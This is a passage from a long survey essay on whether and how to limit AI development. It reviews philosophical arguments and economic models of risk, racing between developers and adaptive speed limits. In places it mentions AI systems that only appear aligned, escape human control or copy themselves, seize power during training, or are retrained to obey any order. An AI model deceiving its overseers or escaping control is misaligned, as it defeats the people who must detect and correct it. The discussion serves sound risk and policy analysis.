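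A better reply is that governments could change the rules of competition without restricting AI. They could tax companies heavily, give every citizen shares, or require every company to have human owners. Bostrom has argued that even a tiny share of a very rich economy would be a fortune. Pueyo answers that food might remain scarce while other production soared, so it could come to cost more than most people could afford. He also doubts that governments could regain power from markets once society depended on the machines. He compares people living on the profits of superintelligent companies to parasites on a far more capable host, and he expects this arrangement to be unstable.

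Pueyo's worst outcome requires governments to do almost nothing, whereas most already tax companies and protect workers to some extent. His argument is more convincing as a warning about timing. Legislators can change the rules he blames more easily before superintelligent companies have political influence. A speed limit on AI would give them more time to do this, but it would achieve little if they left the rules in place.

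Pueyo wants a broader remedy, degrowth, which would replace the pursuit of growth with an economy based on cooperation and sufficiency. For example, companies could publish scores for their effects on society and nature, including how dangerous their software is, and customers and governments could favor companies that score well. He expects weaker competition to slow innovation as well.

### Safer machines and higher falls

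Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that making AI safer could make an eventual disaster worse. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but the chalk would let her climb high enough to die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

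1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to decide which premise is false.

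An optimist would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety is disproportionately hard to achieve, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even if AI helps with safety, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

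These reasons are fairly persuasive if AI keeps getting more powerful, but much weaker if it stops. As an invented example, suppose AI rises one level in power each year, and the harm from a failure doubles with each level. Careless developers have a 50% chance of a failure each year, so their first comes after two years on average, when a failure does 4 units of harm. Careful developers have a 10% chance, so their first comes after ten years on average, when a failure does 1,024 units. Now suppose a ceiling holds AI at level 3, where a failure does 8 units. Careless developers then cause an average of 4 units of harm a year, and careful ones cause 0.8. Safety measures are clearly worthwhile under the ceiling because avoiding failures no longer lets AI keep getting more powerful.

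One reader in the online discussion *ai safety a climb to armageddon* makes a similar point, objecting that Cappelen and colleagues overlook a pause, the main safety measure some campaigners want. They do mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, but leave the details for later work.

The argument also depends on what people do after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when the police can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but is obviously right. An early AI accident prevents a worse one only if people respond by stopping or becoming more careful. If developers would carry on regardless, preventing the accident simply saves lives. The case against safety measures is therefore strongest when a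 small disaster would lead people to adopt a limit. Adopting the limit before the disaster would be better, because nobody would have to die first.

### Obedient AI and dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks AI could be catastrophic even if it never disobeyed anyone. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that the main issue is how much power an AI gives whoever directs it, whether that is a person or the AI itself. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would have been extremely dangerous in its hands.

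Nielsen is particularly worried about "recipes for ruin", instructions simple and cheap enough to follow that an ordinary person or small group could use them to do catastrophic damage. They would be black balls in Bostrom's urn, and Nielsen thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery.

Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but people are poor judges of what undiscovered science might allow. Before physicists understood nuclear fission, it would have seemed absurd that someone could destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Researchers can also find dangerous knowledge by accident. One team made mousepox far more lethal without intending to, which raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox.

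Nielsen admits that he can't prove that recipes for ruin exist. Evidence is scarce because any route to catastrophe that people can already describe would not take superhuman intelligence to find, and publishing a detailed one would be reckless. He thinks physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of what may be hidden in nature. Explaining why evidence is scarce doesn't replace the evidence, so the argument should count for less with anyone who doesn't share Nielsen's intuition.

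The best reply is that well-designed AI would refuse to help a cult and help everyone else defend themselves. Nielsen accepts that defenses matter, especially if they arrive before the weapons. But refusals do not stop an honest scientist from discovering something terrible by accident, and they fail if someone retrains a copy of the AI to obey every order. Defense may also be slower than attack. AI might design a virus and its vaccine in the same week, but factories would need months to make billions of doses, while the virus would spread by itself.

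A narrow limit could delay dangerous research until defenses are ready, as Bostrom suggests, but only if people know which research is dangerous. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that they will not always know, which is the best argument for slowing AI-driven science more generally. Nielsen also considers recipes that no defense could counter. If a cheap one existed, the only protection would probably be to stop the research that leads to it.

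### Control without understanding

Altman and Brockman, writing for OpenAI, warned that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control. This warning can support a limit only if people cannot control an AI they do not understand, and if losing control would be bad even if the AI shared their goals.

The first premise is too broad. Chess programs make moves that grandmasters cannot explain, yet people control them easily because they can only choose moves. The premise is much more plausible for an AI that runs companies, laboratories or armies. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, which gives the premise some support.

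A serious objection to the second premise is that a perfectly aligned AI would let people stay in control if they wanted to. It would explain its plans, offer people choices and stop when told to. Patients already trust surgeons whose work they do not understand, and most of them are better off for it.

Patients can rely on other surgeons, medical boards and courts to check a surgeon's work, but people might have nobody comparable to check a superintelligence, except perhaps another superintelligence that they understood no better. When they most needed to, they could not tell a perfectly aligned AI from one that was only nearly aligned, or from one that was good at appearing aligned. This is a strong reason to limit how far AI exceeds people.

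Even if people could confirm that an AI was well designed, some would still object to leaving it without limits. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine never needs to defer to a human if it knows everything the human knows, so asking for approval could become a formality. People who value government only for its results might accept this, but those who think people should govern themselves, even if they sometimes do it badly, would not. OpenAI takes the second view, describing human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

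### A ban and alignment as separate safeguards

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive AI for thousands of years. They describe four possibilities:

- *Technical plateau.* Extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
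- *Oversight.* Some powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

A ban and alignment are alternative routes to safety, because humanity survives if either one works. A ban would require countries to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up large profits and trust rivals to do the same. For alignment to work, AI systems would have to avoid conflict with people over resources and control, and the philosophers think current training methods are inadequate for this.

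They also argue that safety may not last without a ban. If today's AI is safe, researchers will still build something more powerful, which may not be safe. Even if an AI ignored people and flew off into space, companies would try to build a more useful one. Without a limit, alignment therefore has to succeed with each new generation of AI.

The philosophers estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people. The last column below uses their figures but assumes that a ban has no chance of working.

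| | Chance that a ban works | Risk of destruction | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Believer in a ban | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Even the believer in alignment, who gives it a 50% chance, is safer if a ban is also possible.

However, a limit and alignment may fail together. Suppose the limit fails with probability 0.6 and alignment fails with probability 0.5. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If one cause can make both fail, that probability could be as high as 0.5, in which case the limit fails whenever alignment does and adds no protection.

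A race between companies or countries is the most obvious shared cause, because it makes governments reluctant to accept limits and leaves developers less time for safety. Suppose there is an even chance of a race:

| | Limit fails | Alignment fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| No race | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

The chance that both fail is 0.39, well above 0.3. Preventing the race would cut that chance to 0.06, so an agreement that made rivals less afraid of each other could help more than improving either safeguard alone.

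The philosophers' method can allow for this only if people estimate the chance of alignment in a world where a ban has already failed. In the example, alignment fails 65% of the time in that world, rather than 50%. Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism in *What are the odds?*. He argues that because the safeguards are related, destruction is more likely than it first appears to someone with no idea how well each will work. He adds that people may not know all the options or possible outcomes.

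Safety measures can also make a ban less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a city. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. They conclude that campaigners should use accidents to win support for a ban, though they do not recommend causing them. Their conclusion may be a reason to make companies pay for harm afterwards instead of requiring licenses beforehand.

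Making AI safe does conflict with limiting it, but this is a weak reason to neglect safety. An accident would certainly hurt its victims, but it might not lead to a ban. Cars kill over a million people a year, and countries have not banned them. The philosophers accept that near-accidents might also lead to a ban, so requiring companies to report them could have some of the same political effect without the deaths.

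In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to critics who questioned how likely the routes to survival are. Rory Svarc defended alignment, noting that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. The philosophers answered that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, but people and superintelligence might not be so evenly matched. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that rapid automation could anger enough workers to bring about a ban. The philosophers replied that such unrest has usually only delayed new machines, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline under a law inspired by worries about automation. Angry workers in the United States would also have little influence on policy in China.

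The philosophers accepted Vredenburgh's point that politicians may never see enough risk in a single model to act. But they argued that a careful regulator would eventually impose a ban, because each year of development makes AI harder to give up, and the regulator would count that as part of the risk.

### Aligned AI as a defense

The best argument against limiting well-designed AI is that people may need it for protection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that safe, powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Amodei expects such AI to help protect against dangerous AI as well. A limit would delay both kinds of protection.

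Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that even badly aligned systems might protect people by restraining each other. No human has destroyed humanity, partly because nobody is powerful enough to do it alone and large groups find it hard to cooperate on it. The same might be true of many superintelligent systems. Dung concludes that the four survival stories may leave out others, so estimates based on them tend to be too high. He recommends combining them with estimates based on specific disasters, which tend to be too low because they leave some disasters out.

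Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that having many systems could be safer than having one. If each superintelligence has an even chance of being aligned, people have a 50% chance of surviving when there is only one. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned half might secure about half the world's resources, and people would survive. But the systems might fight instead, and the hostile ones might find it easy to kill people even if outnumbered. Aligned systems might also be weaker if making them safe made them less capable.

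This last possibility is the strongest objection to a limit that only careful developers obey, because such a limit would weaken the AI that people could rely on without restricting the rest. The objection is much weaker against a limit that covers everyone, which would also restrict dangerous AI.

A universal limit would still delay protection against other disasters. Suppose those disasters have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization each year, and aligned AI would halve that chance. A ten-year delay would then add about 0.5 percentage points of risk. At the lower end of Hinton's estimate, a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity, the delay would be worthwhile on this measure if it removed more than a twentieth of that risk. Someone who thinks the total risk from AI is below 0.5% should reject the delay, because it would add more risk than it could remove.

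An aligned AI that protected people from every dangerous AI would have to find and stop the developers of such systems, wherever they were. It would therefore be enforcing a limit on technology, and people might have less say over that limit than over one they had agreed on before building the AI.

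## Economic models of how fast to develop a risky technology

Economists have modeled the choice between fast and slow development as a trade-off between the benefits of having a technology sooner and the possible losses. Unlike maximin, which ignores probabilities, their models need a figure for every risk, and for AI most of those figures are guesses. The models are therefore more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for deciding when to introduce a technology.

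### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept for faster growth.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone about 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, they value staying alive more and extra consumption less. Society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain.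 In general, society should stop when *v* = *g*/*δ*, where *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*, the curvature of utility. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. With *γ* at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With *γ* at 3, it should stop when the total risk reaches about 2%.

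If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of a year's consumption, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of *γ*. Both risk figures are Jones's assumptions, and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

In Jones's other model, people take the whole risk at the moment they adopt the AI. He calculated the largest risk they should accept, depending on what they would get if they survived.

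| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable have little left to gain from money. Longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer, and they offset the risk of extinction directly, since both affect how long people can expect to live. Jones found that giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect, because future generations would live longer too. In one such case, society should accept an extinction risk of about 90% in exchange for doubling everyone's lifespan.

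The weakest assumption is that the risk is fixed, so that waiting never makes the AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model, and in the corrected 2025 calculations a pause was best in some cases. The figures for longer lives also assume that only the risky AI can extend lives. If specialized tools could find the same cures, the acceptable risk would fall back toward the first column.

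### When going faster is safer

Jones compares developing a risky technology with the safe alternative of leaving it alone. But people already live with nuclear weapons, so a world that stopped inventing things would still face some risk every year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technology equally would usually make an existential catastrophe less likely, even if it raised the risk for a while.

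Faster progress can lower total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the yearly risk depends only on the current level, the total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose people have to pass through ten levels before reaching a safe one, and each year at any of the ten carries a 0.1% chance of ruin. If each level takes ten years, the total risk is about 10%. At twice the speed, it is about 5%.

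Their other reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries that grew richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would make the safer period start sooner.

The argument changes if moving to a new level is itself dangerous. Bostrom distinguishes state risk, the danger of remaining at a level, from step risk, the danger of moving up. Suppose each of the ten steps in the example also carries a 1% chance of ruin, and that doubling the speed raises it to 2%. The total risk is then about 18% at normal speed and about 22% at double speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase the total risk if it adds to the danger directly, or if policy fails badly enough. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk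 is typically above zero and could easily be high.

Critics of an earlier version, written by Aschenbrenner alone, doubted that wealth would bring safety. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology. These objections weaken the argument that wealth brings safety, but not the argument about time spent at each level.

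Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that all technology speeds up together. This is its weakest assumption when applied to AI, because a limit on AI would slow only one technology. Their result is therefore a good argument against slowing technology in general, which Jonas and Pueyo wanted to do, but a much weaker one against slowing AI.

### Adopting a technology gradually

People may learn how dangerous a technology is over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous.

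In one model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves harmful, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that they damage learning. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they can be that none is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman consider a technology with a 20% chance of having a disastrous flaw, which would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without trouble, that chance falls to about 8%. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and to speed up later. In their example, half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years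 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

In the model, faster growth is a reason to adopt a better technology more slowly if a disaster would be harmful enough. A more powerful technology does more damage, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the potential gains in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. But in sectors where the harm would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

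Private companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong sectors first, since a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation even if it does terrible harm to a democracy. A tax equal to the damage that companies ignore would solve both problems, but the government would have to know the right rate for every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely and high-risk sectors have to wait until a set date.

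The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about a technology's risks at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. This favors delay, because people could find out whether AI was safe without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, since people may recognize many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread, but they also suggest studying what people could learn from early trials.

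### A two-period example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the way people learn about a technology. The technology is available for two periods. With probability 0.9 it is good, and full use yields a gain of 10 in each period. Otherwise it is bad, and full use causes a one-time loss of 200. People can use it fully now, wait one period, or begin with a trial at a tenth of full scale, the smallest that would reveal whether the technology is good or bad. Waiting reveals this only half the time.

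| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full use in both periods | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 | −2 |
| Wait | 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 | 4.5 |
| Small trial, harm in proportion to scale | (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20) + 0.9 × 10 | 7.9 |
| Small trial, full harm at any scale | (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 200) + 0.9 × 10 | −10.1 |

Waiting yields nothing in the first period. If people then learn whether the technology is good, they use it only if it is. If they don't learn this, they should not use it, because a single period of full use would have an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

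The trial is the best plan when harm grows in proportion to use. It loses a little on average in the first period but always reveals the right choice for the second. Waiting would be better only if it revealed the truth more than about 88% of the time.

The trial is the worst plan if small-scale use can cause the whole disaster. It is better than waiting only if the loss it might cause is below 54, about a quarter of the full loss. A drug that harms its users does roughly a tenth of the damage if a tenth as many people take it, so small trials make sense. They make much less sense for Joy's self-replicating technologies, which could spread after a single accident. AI could resemble either, depending on how it fails. Bad medical advice from a chatbot affects the people who receive it, whereas a system that escapes human control could copy itself.

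Companies may not choose the plan that is best for everyone. Suppose a company receives all of the gains but bears only a quarter of any loss. It expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 from full use and 9.4 from the small trial, so it goes straight to full use, even though the expected result for society is a loss.

### Why a speed limit can be the best rule

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing, as a company scales a technology up, with learning by waiting, as time passes. Scaling up is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how far its interests differ from society's.

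The regulator could use a fixed cap, a tax or some combination of rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that leaves society best off in the worst case. Their Theorem 1 shows that this rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows. The company may go up to that point without charge but no further. The limit rises over time as long as the evidence is reassuring.

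The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator choosing the technology's path directly, because no rule can do better when the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. It then shows that a speed limit never does worse than this direct choice. If the company goes up to the limit, society gets the path that the regulator would have chosen. If the company holds back, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something worth waiting for. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, so society should also turn down any gamble that the company turns down. In the two-period example, the regulator would limit the first period to a tenth of full scale, and a company that privately discovered the technology was bad would stop before reaching that limit.

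In Theorem 2, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when a technology has a finite number of levels, a speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace. This matters because regulators are often tempted to change a policy once companies have responded to it, and companies that expect a change may act to influence it. Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee, but only if they set the same cap and do not penalize the company overall for reaching it, so they can differ only in charges and payments along the way. The regulator would eventually want to revise these, because smoothing them out would make the company more willing to stop early after bad news. A speed limit has no payments to revise, and its next cap is always the one the regulator would choose at that point.

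Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that a fixed tax up to a hard quota gives the best guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company might learn. Its model covered only learning by doing. When people also learn by waiting, the pace of development matters as well as the final level. An adaptive speed limit has much in common with a conditional limit because it rises only as evidence comes in. Amodei's proposed waiting period between building a strong model and using it to build the next one is a simpler speed limit.

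The guarantee protects the regulator against the company's private knowledge and motives, but not against the regulator's own mistakes. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator starts with the right probabilities and knows how much society would gain or lose, which is the hardest part for AI. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals in countries that the regulator cannot reach. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that monitoring and enforcement remain open questions.

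Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, since stronger models had not done significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained is a good reason to value learning by doing, but the lack of harm is a weaker argument, because a technology with a 10% chance of ruin would seem harmless nine times out of ten.

### Buying time for safety research

Waiting can also make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their theorems still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, as people write better laws or develop technical fixes. How long a limit should last then depends on how quickly that happens.

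*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research into stronger AI and safety research. A regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1% a month and that, to keep a rival from taking the lead, no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took most of the figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. In the model, a company going at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

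Without more safety research, the last model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, including the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

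Gan proposes doing the safety research first. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts the full-speed path a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. One version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even at the lowest productivity for which both promises hold. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

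The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The plan also assumes that lessons from current AI models will mostly apply to stronger ones. If they don't, the year of early research is worth much less, and it would be better to pause later. The model treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real rival might speed up if it saw the leader slow down.

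### The cost of delay

Delay deprives people of AI services, and some die as a result. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the most extreme estimate of the loss from delay. Bostrom calculated how many people could live in the galaxies around ours if humanity settled them. Even counting only biological humans, he estimated that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

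Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, a limit on AI that made extinction even slightly less likely would be worth almost any realistic delay.

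That reply relies on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Some philosophers think that failing to create people wrongs nobody, and that only those who live now, or who will live in any case, matter. Bostrom took up a version of this view 23 years later, considering only people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living for about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people longer lives on average when:

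(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom does not conclude that people should launch at such odds, because they could wait for safety research to lower the risk. In his basic model of waiting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom uses 2.5% for *m*₀ and 0.07% for *m*₁. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk is about 10%. A risk that starts at 20% takes a little over three years to fall that far. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, people should launch at once at any risk below about 69%, because they would die waiting for improvements.

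The death rate in this formula is too high for short delays, because the average person has decades to live and most deaths come at the end of that time. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die annually, but the actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With the actual death rate, the best choice under the formula is to wait until the risk falls to about 3%, which takes roughly eight and a half years if it starts at 20%. So even if only living people count, a delay of several years can be worthwhile.

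The model also treats a risk to everyone as equivalent to the certain death of a share of the population, as Jones's does. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would therefore count as worthwhile if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, which suggests that they care about more than average lifespan. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

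Bostrom also argues that people who discount the future or dislike gambling with their lives should usually wait longer. In his view, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly found that people with low incomes have more reason to gamble on growth. Bostrom adds that if specialized AI or ordinary medicine slowed aging first, fewer people would die waiting, and the best launch date might be decades later.

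Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a highly capable system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. He recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months to a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But this plan assumes that building the system is fairly safe and that the main danger comes from deploying it. If a system could escape or seize power during training or internal use, a pause before deployment would come too late.

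Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. An early pause that seems pointless might make people less willing to accept a later one. If companies kept improving chips during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. These risks are reasons to design a limit carefully, and some favor a speed limit over a halt, because a speed limit would let companies and governments keep learning from gradually stronger systems.

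Delaying superintelligence by a year would lose at most the lives it would have saved that year, about 0.8% of the people now alive, while extinction would kill all of them. If only living people count and each death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The threshold is slightly higher if superintelligence would also have reduced other dangers that year, and much lower for anyone who also values future generations.

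## Experiments and past technologies: do groups keep to a limit?

Most economic models of risky technology have a single decision-maker, such as a regulator or company. But several companies and countries are building advanced AI, and each might want the others to keep to a limit while hoping to exceed it alone. Game theorists have worked out when rivals would hold back, and experimenters have tested small groups playing for money. There is also a historical record of scientists and governments trying to limit several dangerous technologies before AI.

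### Why rivals race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by lowering its safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

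Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so a larger *μ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only added risk. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

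*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, teams take every precaution. The table below shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *μ* is 1.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
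| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every column. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Information can also increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. They concluded that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

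In these models, teams choose their level of safety once, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they keep pace with safety because neither wants to lose its future profits. At intermediate risk either outcome is stable, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

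Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% a year if both advanced only as fast as safety did. The firms would rather race together than slow down together unless racing carries a constant risk of disaster of about 10% a year or more. Most people would want a limit at a much lower risk. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to others.

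Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms are less able to hold back when they can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before anyone responds. This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, because the effect of knowing that a rival is close depends on how a team can respond. This knowledge makes a team more reckless if it can only speed up, but it makes an agreement possible if the team can threaten to resume racing when the rival does.

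Commercial self-interest may not be enough to stop a technological race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, firms in a more fragmented industry spend a larger share of the same total resources on speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, regulation of resources and binding commitments can help in some of these cases.

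### Games about avoiding a shared loss

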